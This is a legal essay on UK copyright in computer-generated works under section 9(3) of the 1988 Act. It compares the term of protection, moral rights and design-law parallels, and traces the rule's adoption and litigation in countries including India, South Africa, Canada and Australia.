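Their logic is sound, but the old test made the contradiction easier to avoid, because labour is less personal than creativity. A weather service that ran hundreds of stations and paid people to check the readings had done a lot of work, and a judge in 1990 could have credited that work to the service as arranger without deciding that anybody had composed the map. Older cases had protected directories and similar compilations largely for the effort of collecting the information. A strict lawyer might have replied that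 whoever did the work was the human author, as Ertel was of his letter grids, but few judges would have felt bound to dismiss the claim. Since *Infopaq* and *Football Dataco*, effort of that kind no longer counts towards originality.

The contradiction dates from 1988, and the newer test made it harder to ignore. Going back to the skill and labour test would help the weather service but do little for the tea company, whose employee typed one line. The developer of the image model put a great deal of skill and labour into the model, but did so before anyone asked it for a picture of a heron.

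## What the arranger receives, and the parallel rule for designs

If a court resolves the originality problem in the arranger's favour, the arranger gets much the same control over a work as an illustrator would. Section 16 of the 1988 Act lets every copyright owner control copying, the sale of copies and use online, whether a person or a machine made the work. For text, drama and music, it also covers performance and adaptation. The tea company could stop its rival from printing the heron or putting it on a website, at least if the rival had copied the whole picture. The arranger's copyright differs from an illustrator's in how long it lasts and in the personal rights that come with it.

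### Fifty years from making

Under section 12(2) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, copyright in a human author's picture expires 70 years after the end of the year in which the author dies. Under section 12(7), copyright in a computer-generated picture expires 50 years after the end of the year in which it is made, whoever the arranger is.

Suppose the image service returns the heron in 2026 and the tea company's employee dies in 2080. If she shaped the picture closely enough to be its author, the copyright lasts until 31 December 2150. If she only typed one line, it lasts until 31 December 2076. The company owns the copyright either way, but if she is the author, the expiry date depends on when she dies, which may be decades after she leaves the company.

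The gap was smaller when a human author's copyright lasted for life plus 50 years. If the author died in the year the work was made, its copyright expired at the same time as that of a computer-generated work from the same year. Regulations that took effect on 1 January 1996, following an EU directive, raised the human term to life plus 70 years but left the computer-generated term unchanged. Since then, copyright in a British author's picture has lasted at least 20 years longer than copyright in a computer-generated picture made in the same year. Even an anonymous picture is protected for longer, for 70 years from its making or, if it is released to the public within that time, 70 years from its release.

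If a foreign author's picture originates abroad, section 12(6) normally limits its UK term to the term in its country of origin. But section 12(7) disapplies all the subsections before it, including 12(6). Read literally, it would give an American firm 50 years of UK protection for a picture made with a single prompt that has no copyright in the United States, provided the firm met the UK's other conditions. No court has ruled on the point.

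These dates may help to explain why hardly anyone has relied on section 9(3). An owner who can plausibly name a human author gets a longer copyright and avoids the originality problem, so the tea company has good reason not to describe its heron as computer-generated unless it must. Nobody can tell from the picture whether it had a human author, so somebody who finds an old tea box in 2077 will not know whether the heron is free to copy or protected for another 73 years. The exception for old works whose author nobody can identify, now in section 57, may not help, because the tea company's name will probably still be on the box.

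### No right to a credit

Human authors also have moral rights. Section 77 gives them the right to be named, which they must first assert in writing, and section 80 lets them object to distortion of the work that harms their honour or reputation. An author can waive these rights but cannot sell them. Sections 79 and 81 exclude computer-generated works from both rights.

A freelance illustrator who had painted the heron could therefore insist on a credit, and might be able to object if the company put the bird in a top hat to advertise gin. An arranger has neither right unless a contract grants it. This is convenient for the tea company, which has no waivers to collect. The employee also loses little, because employed authors have few moral rights against their employers. An employer need not credit them, and they can object to distortion only if it has publicly named them as the authors.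 The lack of these rights matters most to people who generate pictures on their own account and license them to others.

The related right in section 84, which lets a person object to being falsely named as the author of a work, does apply to machine-made pictures. If the company printed a well-known illustrator's name under the heron, she could object, although she could not have claimed credit for the picture if she had only arranged for it to be made.

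### A company as the author

A company that is itself the arranger is the author and owns the copyright from the start under section 11(1). If a court decided that the employee was the arranger, the company would have to rely on the employer rule in section 11(2). The copyright term is the same in both cases. The difference matters if the employee's contract lets her keep the rights in pictures she makes, because that clause could defeat the company's claim only if she was the arranger.

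The arranger's rights are closer to a record company's than to a painter's. In 1988 sound recordings and films were also protected for 50 years from making or release, and a company could be their author. The lack of moral rights fits the same pattern. The drafters wanted to reward whoever had paid for and organised the machine's work, and they recognised nobody as its creator.

Section 9(3) does not require an investment, so it offers 50 years of protection even to a tea company that spent a few pence. The later database right does require one, and lasts only 15 years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thinks that compilations of weather data, one of the examples behind the 1988 rule, now probably qualify for the database right, which would suit the weather service better.

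### The same rule for designs

The 1988 Act also applied the idea to designs, meaning the shape or appearance of products. Under section 214(2), if a design has no human designer, the person who makes the necessary arrangements counts as the designer for unregistered design right, which arises automatically. The Act added a nearly identical provision to the Registered Designs Act 1949, as section 2(4), for designs that owners register with the Intellectual Property Office (IPO).

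Since Brexit the UK has also had a supplementary unregistered design right, carried over from EU law. This right has no such provision. Suppose the tea company asks an AI system for a new tin, and the system produces one shaped like an egg, with herons around the lid.

| Right | What it covers on the tin | Main test | Longest term | If no human designed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The herons, as a picture | Original | 50 years from making | The arranger is the author |
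| Registered design | The whole appearance | New, with individual character | 25 years, with renewals | The arranger is the author |
| UK unregistered design | The egg shape, but not surface decoration | Original and not commonplace | 15 years from creation or 10 from first sale, whichever ends first | The arranger is the designer |
| Supplementary unregistered design | The whole appearance | New, with individual character | 3 years from disclosure | No rule |

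In design law, the arranger gets the same term of protection as a human designer, and designers have no moral rights. An owner therefore doesn't get longer protection by claiming that a person created the design.

The rule also makes most sense for registered designs, because they do not have to be original. The tin must be new and give a different overall impression from earlier designs. A court can assess both by comparing products, without asking whose creativity the tin expresses, so the contradiction in section 9(3) does not arise.

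The design provisions, however, have seen little use either. The UK government, in its *Consultation on changes to the UK designs framework* (2025), said they appeared to have been "rarely relied on to date" and were legally untested. The originality problem cannot fully explain this, since it does not affect registered designs. One likely reason is that other ownership rules decided most commercial cases. Employers owned their employees' designs, and until October 2014 customers owned the designs they commissioned and paid for, so it was seldom necessary to identify the arranger.

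It would also be hard to know whether people had relied on the provisions. Registered designs, unlike copyright, have a public register, but the IPO does not ask applicants whether they used AI. A company could have registered a hundred computer-generated tin designs without anyone noticing, unless a competitor challenged one in court.

### The designs review of 2025 and 2026

The government opened its consultation on 4 September 2025, and according to CMS's *UK Design Law Consultation Spotlight Series* (2025) it ran until 27 November. The three main options for computer-generated designs were to keep the provisions, reform them or remove them. The government preferred removal, as it did for section 9(3). It also suggested an optional measure of asking applicants whether they had used AI, and possibly cancelling a registration for bad faith if the answer was false.

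The UK government argued that the provisions on computer-generated designs had little evident value. It said removing them would treat all the design rights alike and end any conflict with the originality requirement in unregistered design right. The conflict is less settled there than in copyright, because judges have applied both the old skill-and-labour test and the intellectual creation test to the design right. The government noted that merging the two unregistered rights into one without an originality requirement would also end the conflict.

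Its main policy concern was that AI systems can produce huge numbers of designs quickly. A registered design must be new, so every machine-made design that is published makes it a little harder for a human designer to register the next one. The risk is real, but removing the provisions would do little to reduce it, because a published design counts against later ones whether or not anybody owns it. Removal would help only if people generated the designs because they expected protection, and the government said it knew of no evidence that the provisions encouraged investment in generative AI.

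An earlier call for views, in 2022, had produced little useful evidence. Some respondents wanted protection for computer-generated designs, but the government realised they meant designs people had made with a computer's help, which the ordinary rules already cover.

CIPA (2025), the professional body for patent attorneys, told the consultation that the government should keep the provisions because they "provide clarity as they are". It feared that new definitions of computer-generated and computer-assisted designs would lead to litigation, and wanted mass filings dealt with in another way. Provisions that no court has interpreted offer limited clarity, but they at least ensure that a machine-made design can have an owner. The Design Council was more worried, and said in *Changes to the UK designs framework 2025* (2025) that concerns about bad actors using AI to flood markets were legitimate.

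The government published its formal response on 4 November 2026. As Young (2026) reported in *Registered design disputes to get small claims court route for first time*, the IPO will gain powers to check whether a design is new and has individual character, which it stopped doing in 2006. The government will also consider letting it refuse applications made in bad faith. These checks should catch people who use AI to register copies of existing products, but not those who file thousands of new designs. Both provisions on computer-generated designs remain in force until Parliament has time to change the statutes.

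### What repeal would leave for music and video

Copyright in AI-made music and video does not depend on section 9(3). Section 5A of the 1988 Act defines a sound recording as a recording from which sounds can be reproduced, and section 5B defines a film as a recording from which a moving image can be produced. Neither definition mentions a human performer, composer or camera operator.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore expects repeal to mainly affect text and images that AI generates without a human creator. The table shows how this applies to things the tea company might generate and release in 2026 with no human author. Each copyright runs to the end of the year given.

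| Output | UK copyright now | If section 9(3) did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a heron | 2076 | None |
| Words of a booklet about tea | 2076 | None |
| Page layout of the booklet | 2051 | 2051 |
| Tune and lyrics of a jingle | 2076 | None |
| Recording of the jingle | 2096 | 2096 |
| Video advertisement | 2076 | 2076 |

Since 2013, copyright in a sound recording published within 50 years of its making has lasted for 70 years from publication, so the recording outlasts the tune. Copyright in a film normally lasts until 70 years after the death of the last to die of its director, its writers and the composer of its music. If the film has none of these people, the term is 50 years from making. A small human contribution can therefore lengthen the term considerably. If the employee wrote the dialogue for the video and died in 2080, the copyright in it would last until the end of 2150.

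Musicians would also lose some protection, although the department mentions only text and images. Without section 9(3), a rival could hire a singer to perform the jingle's tune and words, as long as it did not copy the recording. For an advertiser, the tune may be the valuable part. A rival could also retype the booklet, but not photocopy its pages.

Still pictures would lose the most protection, but their owners might have a simple way round the repeal. Under section 17(4), making a photograph of any image in a film counts as copying the film. If the tea company generated a two-second clip of a heron lifting one foot and printed a frame from it on the boxes, a rival who reproduced that frame would apparently infringe the copyright in the clip. A judge might be reluctant to let a company protect an otherwise unprotected picture by animating it, but the definition of a film sets no minimum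 length.

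## Where the rule was copied

If the UK repealed the rule, it would remain in force elsewhere. At least six other legislatures adopted a version of it between 1992 and 2001. All six name an author for computer-generated work, but they differ on the points that cause trouble in the UK: what "computer-generated" means, what makes a work original, and how long the copyright lasts.

| Place | Provision | Year | Statutory meaning of "computer-generated" | Term for such works | Decisions |
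|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Copyright Act 1978, section 1, "author" | 1992 amendment | None, but the courts use the UK definition | No special term | *Haupt* (2006), which found the rule did not apply; a later ruling on a sleep-out database |
| New Zealand | Copyright Act 1994, section 5(2)(a) | 1994 | No human author, as in the UK | 50 years from making | None known |
| India | Copyright Act 1957, section 2(d)(vi) | 1994 amendment | None | No special term | A Copyright Office order of August 2026, under appeal |
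| Hong Kong | Copyright Ordinance, section 11(3) | 1997 | No human author, as in the UK | 50 years from making | None known |
| Ireland | Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000, section 21(f) | 2000 | The author is not an individual | 70 years from lawful release to the public | None known |
| Kenya | Copyright Act 2001, section 2, "author" | 2001 | None | No special term | None known |

Ireland left the Commonwealth in 1949, and Hong Kong left it with the handover to China on 1 July 1997, a few days after its copyright ordinance took effect. Both had inherited British copyright law and kept drafting in the same style. Kenya took its wording from South Africa. India's rule differs from the others in naming "the person who causes the work to be created" instead of the person who makes the necessary arrangements.

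### New Zealand, Hong Kong and Ireland

New Zealand and Hong Kong copied the UK provisions almost word for word, so the tea company's heron would raise the same questions there as in the UK. The main difference is the test for originality. Neither place had to follow the CJEU, and courts in both still look for skill, labour and judgement. The weather service could therefore still rely on its labour in either place, but the tea company, which typed only one line, could not.

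No New Zealand court is known to have relied on section 5(2)(a). The nearest ruling is a 2023 patent case, in which the High Court held that Stephen Thaler could not name his AI system as the inventor in a patent application because an inventor has to be a natural person. The patent statute has no equivalent of section 5(2)(a), so the case is little guide to how a court would treat a machine-made picture.

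In 2018 New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment opened a review of the whole Copyright Act with an issues paper that invited comments on whether the rule for computer-generated works was working. The rule has not been amended since. A trade agreement with the EU is likely to force some change to the Act, because it commits New Zealand to lengthening the ordinary copyright term from life plus 50 years to life plus 70. If Parliament keeps the 50-year term for computer-generated works, the two terms will differ in the same way they have in the UK since 1996.

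Since Brexit, the UK has been free to exempt computer-generated works from the originality requirement, but Ireland is still bound by EU law and probably cannot. In the football fixtures case, the CJEU held that a member state can give a database copyright only if the database is its author's own intellectual creation. An Irish company that had a computer compile a table without any creative human input would apparently get nothing from section 21(f), whatever the Irish parliament intended. The CJEU has not ruled so directly on pictures and text, but it treats "work" as a single concept across the EU, so an Irish judge has much less room than an English one to read the rule as an exception to originality.

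The Irish term is also peculiar, because it runs from the day somebody lawfully makes the work available to the public. Read literally, this means copyright in a computer-generated picture that stays in a company's files never expires.

Hong Kong reviewed the rule most recently and kept it. In July 2024 its government opened a two-month consultation on copyright and AI and proposed leaving the provisions on computer-generated works unchanged. The government thought the existing wording was broad enough to cover AI. It argued that protection encourages people to create and invest, that a test based on the facts of each case could handle many kinds of AI system, and that the parties could settle ownership by contract. In February 2025 it told legislators that it would not amend the provisions.

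These are respectable reasons, but nobody knows how well the flexible test works, because no Hong Kong judge has had to choose between a developer and a user. Contracts do not bind outsiders, such as the rival that copies the heron. As for investment, anybody could generate a picture for pennies by the time of the consultation, so a promise of 50 years' protection can hardly be what persuades an employee to type a sentence. Hong Kong did gain continuity. Businesses there can go on drafting contracts on the assumption that somebody owns the output, which is worth something even if the assumption has never been tested.

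### South Africa and the two brothers-in-law

South Africa's appeal court has come closest to applying a copied version of the rule. In *Haupt* (2006), it held that the databases in question were not computer-generated, because a programmer, Coetzee, had created them with the help of his own software.

Anton Haupt and Christopher Brewer were brothers-in-law who worked for the advertising business Brewer's Almanac. In 1998 the business asked Coetzee to write a program that could search the results of a large survey of media audiences. Haupt left at the end of July that year, and Coetzee kept developing the program for him in return for a fifth of gross sales.

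In May 2001 Brewer wrote to Coetzee, insisting on strict confidence, and asked to use Coetzee's conversion program for a survey product of his own. They had a written agreement by July. Coetzee sent pieces of the source code to Brewer's programmer, Bento, when Bento got stuck. Haupt found out by accident while investigating why his program was malfunctioning at a client, Nasionale Pers. The cause was a very similar rival program on the same system.

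The trial took 33 court days, many of them spent on who had first had the idea, which turned out to be irrelevant. The Supreme Court of Appeal complained that the questions that did matter had received "scant attention". They included what kind of work each item was, because South African law defines an author in three ways:

- The author of a literary work, including a table or database, is the person who first makes or creates it.
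- The author of a computer program is the person who exercises control over its making.
- The author of either kind of work, if it is computer-generated, is the person who undertook the necessary arrangements.

The Act did not say when a work is computer-generated. The court adopted the UK definition, noting that it matched the remarks in the gasket case, *Payen*, and that an Australian review committee had recommended the same meaning for software. This brought into South African law the UK's condition that the work have no human author, which the legislature had not written down. Because Coetzee was the human author of his databases, the arrangements rule did not apply.

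Haupt still won the copyright in the program because he had controlled its writing, and this reasoning is more interesting for AI than what the court said about arrangements. He could not write code, but he had told Coetzee in detail what he wanted, checked and approved the work as it came in, and could have redirected or stopped the project at any time. The court held that a person need not be a programmer to control the writing of a program, so Haupt was the legal author of software that Coetzee had written.

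Someone who directs an AI coding agent as Haupt directed Coetzee, with detailed instructions and regular checks, seems to be in a similar position. However, the court stressed that Coetzee had accepted Haupt's authority, which software cannot do. If controlling a program still makes someone its author, a closely supervised AI program would have a human author in South Africa. The arrangements rule, which the Act extends to programs, would then cover only those that nobody supervised.

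The court found infringement even though Bento had taken only 63 lines out of several thousand, because they were the lines he had found too difficult to write himself, which made them a substantial part. Coetzee, Brewer and Brewer's company were all liable.

The court also rejected the argument that a work needs a minimal degree of creativity. South African law required skill, judgement or labour, as English law then did, and the judges did not decide whether to move towards the stricter Canadian approach. So an arranger in South Africa, like one in New Zealand, can still rely on effort. The contradiction between requiring originality and having no human author remains, but in the milder form it had in 1988.

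A later South African case interpreted "arrangements" more broadly. It concerned the database behind a charity sleep-out that people joined through a website. According to Mondaq's *copyright joint ownership and databases*, the judge cited the rule that the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertook the arrangements, and held that the organiser was the author of the database. The organiser had thought of the sleep-out, which led directly to the database, and had arranged for the website to be made.

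An English court might have been more hesitant about the first of those reasons. In *Slater v Wimmer* the expedition company that had thought of the Everest skydive was not the producer of the film about it. Arranging the website is better evidence, since the website collected the data. The result could also be explained without any special rule if the organiser's staff had designed the database in the course of their jobs. This difficulty recurs in these cases because a person whose claim is strong enough to win as arranger usually has some other claim as well.

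### What India left out

India's clause covers any literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work "which is computer-generated", but the Act does not define the phrase or require that the work have no human author. An Indian court could adopt the UK definition, as the South African court did, or it could give the words their ordinary meaning and include a picture that a designer has shaped through extended prompting.

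The choice would matter less in India than in the UK, because India has no shorter term for computer-generated works and does not exclude them from moral rights. A designer would hold the same copyright, lasting for her life plus 60 years, whether she counted as the artist or as the person who caused the picture to be created. A rival would therefore gain little by disputing which she was.

The missing definition also makes the originality problem less severe. In India, the person who caused a work to be created may also have contributed something creative to it, so a work can be both computer-generated and original.

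India's law, however, does not suit a company as author. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 60 years, and a company does not die, so the 60 years would never begin. In *Tech Plus Media v Jyoti Janda* (2014), a case about the contents of a news website, the Delhi High Court held that a company can own copyright but cannot be an author in the ordinary sense. In *Navigators Logistics v Kashif Qureshi* (2018), it rejected a firm's claim to copyright in a customer list, partly because the firm had identified no human author. The UK minister who introduced the 1988 rule, by contrast, expected that the author would often be a corporate body. In India, the tea company would be wiser to name the employee as author and rely on the rule that gives an employer the copyright in its staff's work.

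### *Suryast* in India and Canada

Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, was the first person to test the Indian clause with an AI picture. He used an app called RAGHAV, which redraws one picture in the style of another. He gave it a photograph he had taken of a sunset and a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and chose a number to set how strongly to apply the style. The app produced the brushstrokes, colours and textures of the result, which Sahni named *Suryast*.

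Sahni first applied to the Indian Copyright Office with the app as the only author and failed. He applied again with himself and the app as co-authors, and the office registered the picture in November 2020. Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author* reports that on 25 November 2021 the office sent Sahni a withdrawal notice asking about the app's legal status. The notice cited two clauses of the Act. Under one, the artist is the author of an artistic work, and under the other, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes it to be created.

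Sahni replied on 8 December that the Registrar had no power to review his own decision or withdraw a registration after granting it, and could only ask a high court to correct the register. Sahni expected neither a court application nor a reasoned decision on his 17-page response. The entry was still publicly listed when a Canadian law clinic checked several years later. India never formally decided whether registering an AI co-author had been wrong.

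The Indian Act did not require Sahni to name the app as a co-author. He had taken the photograph, chosen the style and started the process, and no other person sought to be named as author, so he would have had a good claim to sole authorship. He named the app because he wanted a test case, as he put it on his LinkedIn profile.

The US Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast*, and its review board found that the work lacked the necessary human authorship. Canada, which has no rule on computer-generated works, registered it on 1 December 2021, six days after the Indian notice, again with Sahni and the app as co-authors.

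According to CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, the Canadian Intellectual Property Office does not examine online applications. Its system issues the certificate instantly, and the office neither verifies the particulars nor accepts a copy of the work. Law firms in several countries reported the Canadian registration of *Suryast* as a milestone, but no Canadian official had decided that a machine could be an author. The certificate still has legal force because Canadian law presumes that a registered work has copyright and that the registered owner owns it. Anybody who wants to copy *Suryast* would have to prove otherwise.

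CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the office to correct the entry. The office replied that this was not its job and suggested legal advice. On 8 July 2024 the clinic applied to the Federal Court, asking it to declare that *Suryast* has no copyright or, failing that, that Sahni is its only author, and to strike out the registration (CIPPIC 2024).

The clinic argues that the app cannot be an author because an author must be human, and that Sahni contributed only ideas. It says that choosing a photograph, a very popular painting and a number was too mechanical to amount to the skill and judgement that Canadian law requires. It relies on affidavits in which Sahni and Raghav Gupta, the app's creator, accept that a user may not be able to control what image the app will generate.

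The second part is open to question because *Suryast* began as Sahni's own photograph, and a photographer makes choices too. If the sunset is still recognisable under the swirls, he has a fair claim to the composition, just as an illustrator has a claim to a sketch that an AI system turns into a painting. CIPPIC's fallback, that Sahni is the sole author, may be the better answer.

Sahni told the court that he and the AI app RAGHAV are both authors. He points out that the Canadian Act already accepts non-human "makers" of films, and he says the app made its own interpretation of his inputs. But he also says that Parliament, not the courts, should decide whether an AI system can be an author. If so, the certificate he is defending is hard to justify, because it names an AI author and Parliament hasn't recognised AI authors.

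CIPPIC must also show that it has a right to bring the case. Canadian law lets "any interested person" apply to correct the register, and the clinic has no commercial stake in the picture. The clinic says the phrase must be read broadly because otherwise nobody would challenge an entry like this one. HPK (2026), who writes a Canadian copyright blog, called the application "apparently unprecedented" and questioned whether an interest in the legal issue is enough. Sahni takes no position on this question. If the court decides it against the clinic, the case could end without a ruling on machine authorship.

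In June 2026 the court allowed the music publishers' trade body to take part, and Music Publishers Canada (2026) filed its submissions on 15 July, the latest step in the two-year-old case. It argues that only a human can be an author, but that judges should consider how much skill and judgement a person contributed to each work instead of applying a blanket rule against works made with AI.

### Thaler's picture before the Indian Registrar

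Sahni has also represented Stephen Thaler, whose failed attempt to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* produced the leading American ruling. Thaler applied in India in May 2022, naming his AI system, DABUS, as author and himself as owner. After nearly four years without a decision, he went to court, and the Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026) lists Sahni among his lawyers. *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* (Singhal, 2026) reports that on 9 April the court gave the Registrar of Copyrights until eight weeks after a hearing later that month to rule.

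The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, ruled on 31 August. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) gives his reasons and is the fullest official attempt to apply any version of the rule to an AI picture.

Thaler's evidence showed more human involvement than his American case had suggested. He had trained DABUS on photographs he had taken, a selection of thesaurus entries and English sentences, and short descriptions linking words to pictures. The system then varied its own internal activity, detected the patterns that emerged, reinforced the strongest and turned the result into an image. Thaler typed no prompt and did not choose the composition.

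The Registrar first considered whether the picture was original. The Indian Supreme Court's test, from *Eastern Book Company v D.B. Modak* (2008), requires a minimal degree of creativity, and his office had earlier objected that this meant human intellectual effort. Rajeshwari Hariharan, a senior advocate he had appointed to give independent advice, argued that originality concerns the work, while authorship concerns the person the law credits with it. The Registrar accepted this distinction and rejected the objection. He found the picture original because its arrangement of forms and colours was not trivial, nobody had shown that it was copied, and Thaler had not fixed the result in advance.

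This is close to the UK government's 2024 suggestion of asking whether the work would have been original if a human had made it. The Registrar felt able to adopt it without new legislation. He relied partly on the argument that Parliament was unlikely to have written a clause on computer-generated works that could never apply, which is also the strongest argument for section 9(3). India's older test, as worded, was no easier to satisfy than the modern English one, since both ask for creativity. The difference is that the Registrar was willing to look for creativity in the picture.

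Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, welcome the separation of the two questions but doubt that the creativity finding follows from the precedent. The Supreme Court spoke of discernment and choice, and a system that varies its settings at random until one pattern becomes strong may exercise neither. They rightly note that the precedent concerned human editors. The Registrar would have to reply that the statute extended the idea to machines, and he limited his finding to the material before him.

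He then turned to who had caused the picture to be created. Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause and that he was only an "upstream" one. The Registrar replied that the clause requires a person, and DABUS is not one in law. It covers whoever was responsible for the work coming into existence, regardless of which device produced the final pixels. Thaler alone had built and configured the system, supplied its material and started the process, so he was the person who caused the work to be created.

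The Registrar considered the picture original but refused the application. He had offered to let Thaler name himself as author, but Thaler declined unless the register also recorded DABUS as the generator. An entry naming DABUS as author and Thaler as owner would have been impossible to justify, since a machine cannot own copyright or transfer it. Thaler could apparently have registered the picture in his own name.

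The most useful part for the tea company is the Registrar's test, which requires a connection with the particular work. Owning or designing an AI system does not make somebody the author of all its output, so the test would exclude the developer of a general image model. The Registrar also declined to use the law on film producers as a guide, because the Indian Act describes producers and computer-generated works in different words. The film cases that dominate the English reading of "arrangements" would therefore carry little weight in Delhi.

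It is less clear whether the employee who typed one line would qualify. The Registrar says in one place that the question is about "the initiator of the work", and she did start it. Elsewhere he requires creative control over the work as well as "proximate and material arrangements" for making it. She made an arrangement of sorts, but she controlled very little. Nanda and Subramanian criticise him for treating the initiator and the "mastermind" as the same person, when with AI they can be different people.

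The confusion comes from his sources. He took the idea of a mastermind from two American cases, one about a photograph of Oscar Wilde and the other about a consultant on the film *Malcolm X*. Both were about who was the author of a work made by people, and anyone who met that test in the UK would be an ordinary human author who did not need section 9(3). The overlap is not a problem for the Indian clause, which does not require that a work have no human author. But the test may not cover the one-line heron, because the more creative control it requires, the fewer machine-made works will meet it.

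Like Jones, the designer of Pocket Money, Thaler had done all the human work himself. He had built the system, supplied the data and started the machine, so the Registrar did not have to decide which of these acts counted most. The Registrar would have had to decide if a photographer had supplied the pictures, a company had built the system and an employee had switched it on.

Thaler appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the court issued notice on the appeal, which calls on the other side to respond. An official, not a judge, made the ruling under appeal, and the court can depart from any part of it.

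### India's overdue paper

The Indian government at first saw no need to change the law. In February 2024 a minister told Parliament that existing copyright and patent law was well equipped to protect AI-generated works and that no separate right was planned. Thaler cited the statement in his favour. The Registrar replied that the statement was consistent with protecting such works through the person who causes them to be created, and that it did not imply a machine could be an author.

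In April 2025 the ministry responsible for copyright set up an eight-member committee to examine whether the law was adequate after all. Rediff's *AI Copyright* reports that its head, Himani Pande, promised a second working paper on whether AI-generated content can have copyright and who its author would be. The first had appeared in December 2025, and the committee said the second would take two months. It was still not ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi High Court may have to interpret the clause before the committee says whether India should keep it.

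## What happened in Commonwealth countries without the rule

Australia, Canada and Singapore also modelled their copyright law on Britain's, but none of them has a provision naming an author for computer-generated work. Their judges have had to apply the ordinary rules to machine output, as the UK government expected British judges to do when it published its 1986 white paper. The Australian cases are the most detailed. In three disputes between 2009 and 2012, the courts examined step by step how a television schedule, a set of telephone directories and a library of safety documents were made.

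### Nine's television schedule

IceTV sold an electronic guide to Australian television for about A$3 a week. Subscribers could use it to record programmes and skip the advertisements, which provided most of Nine Network's revenue. IceTV had failed to get licences from the commercial broadcasters, so its staff predicted each week's programmes from earlier weeks and corrected their predictions against published guides. Publishers compiled those guides from a weekly schedule that Nine sent them, and Nine sued IceTV for copying the schedule.

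People did most of the work on the television schedule at issue in *IceTV Pty Limited v Nine Network Australia Pty Limited* (2009), decided by the High Court of Australia. Nine's director of programming pencilled the evening programmes into a notebook up to nine months ahead, and a colleague filled the other slots in a spreadsheet. Another employee copied both onto a paper grid and typed the result into a database. Several people wrote or collected the programme descriptions. About two weeks before broadcast, an employee generated the schedule from the database and emailed it to publishers of television guides.

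IceTV accepted that the schedule had copyright, so the court did not have to identify its author. Nine still lost, because IceTV had taken only times and titles, and there are very few ways to write that a programme starts at half past eight. Nine's staff had put a lot of work into choosing programmes that would attract viewers, not into how the schedule expressed the information.

The computer had nothing to do with this result. The case became important because all six judges stressed that copyright in a text depends on an author. Three of them pointed out that UK law names an author for computer-generated works and Australian law does not. They also criticised how the case had proceeded without anyone establishing who wrote the schedule. McCutcheon (2012), in *The vanishing author in computer-generated works*, takes one of their remarks to suggest that the designer of Nine's database might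 have counted as an author if Nine had identified that person.

### Telstra's directories

In 2002 Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, established copyright in its directories based on the labour and money it had spent compiling them. After *IceTV*, it sued rival publishers over copyright in the White Pages and Yellow Pages for 11 regions, and lost both at trial and on appeal.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd* (2010), Telstra and its subsidiary Sensis filed 91 affidavits explaining how they made their phone directories. Staff sold advertisements, updated customers' records and checked entries. From October 2003 a system called Genesis held the listings, about 15 per cent of which staff had typed in by hand. House rules governed fonts, abbreviations, spacing and the sorting of names such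 as Mc and Mac, and the software enforced most of them. Genesis automatically carried over the previous year's edition as the starting point for each new one. A program called Book Extract then selected the listings for a region, sorted them and saved them as they would be printed.

Two employees operated Book Extract. One, Mr Cooper, started the 2009 White Pages for the town of Port Macquarie by opening a series of folders on his computer and entering the directory's code, a printer and a date. He then left the system to build the file overnight. Perram J accepted that a program is a tool and that the person controlling it will ordinarily be the author of what it makes. But that person must shape the form of the work, and Mr Cooper had specified little more than a place and a year. Perram J compared the software to an aircraft on autopilot, which "is flying itself". The employee who typed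 one line to get the tea company's heron is in much the same position as Mr Cooper, although she had some kind of picture in mind.

The directories had cost a great deal to compile, mainly because the listings had to be gathered and checked. After *IceTV*, only the effort of putting the listings into their final form counted towards copyright, and software did that work. Perram J compared gathering the data to the journeys behind a guidebook or the research behind a history, which are essential to the book but are not part of writing it. The 2002 case did not help Telstra, because nobody had raised the effect of automation in it. Perram J would have overruled it so far as it was inconsistent with his reasoning.

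Perram J thought the directories would have been original if people had done the extracting and sorting by hand. On the trial judge's reasoning, even a handmade directory might not have been original. She said Sensis had designed its system to limit originality, and that it was hard to see how the company could have written many of the system's rules differently.

Australian law presumes that a published work has copyright if the publisher's name is on it, unless the contrary is established. Telstra relied on this presumption, but the court held that the evidence, nearly all of it Telstra's own, had established the contrary. A publisher that gave less evidence about its software might have kept the benefit of the presumption.

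### The safety data sheets

Australian suppliers of hazardous substances must provide a safety data sheet for each product. Acohs produced these sheets and kept the components of about 200,000 of them in a database. When a customer asked for a sheet, Acohs's program collected the components, assembled the HTML (the code that tells a browser what to display) and sent it to the customer's screen. A competitor, Ucorp, copied sheets and their HTML, and Acohs claimed copyright in both.

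The Federal Court of Australia's *Acohs Pty Ltd v Ucorp Pty Ltd* (2012) divided this material according to what people had done:

- **The HTML had no copyright.** The staff who entered the data did not write code. The programmers had written fragments of it in the late 1990s, but the trial judge thought it artificial to treat them as writing the code for thousands of sheets that did not yet exist. The two groups were not joint authors because they had not collaborated.
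- **Sheets that Acohs's own specialists composed had copyright.** One of them, a chemical engineer called Nga Dam, chose the relevant subheadings and risk phrases from menus and wrote short passages where necessary. She saw only data-entry screens until the sheet was finished, but that did not stop her from being its author.
- **Sheets that staff transcribed from other firms had no copyright.** Their job was to reproduce every word, so they were only copying.

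Acohs therefore lost its claim to the machine's output but kept its claim to its specialists' work. The Federal Court of Australia later recorded an order forbidding Ucorp to copy the sheets listed as "Authored by ACOHS" without a licence.

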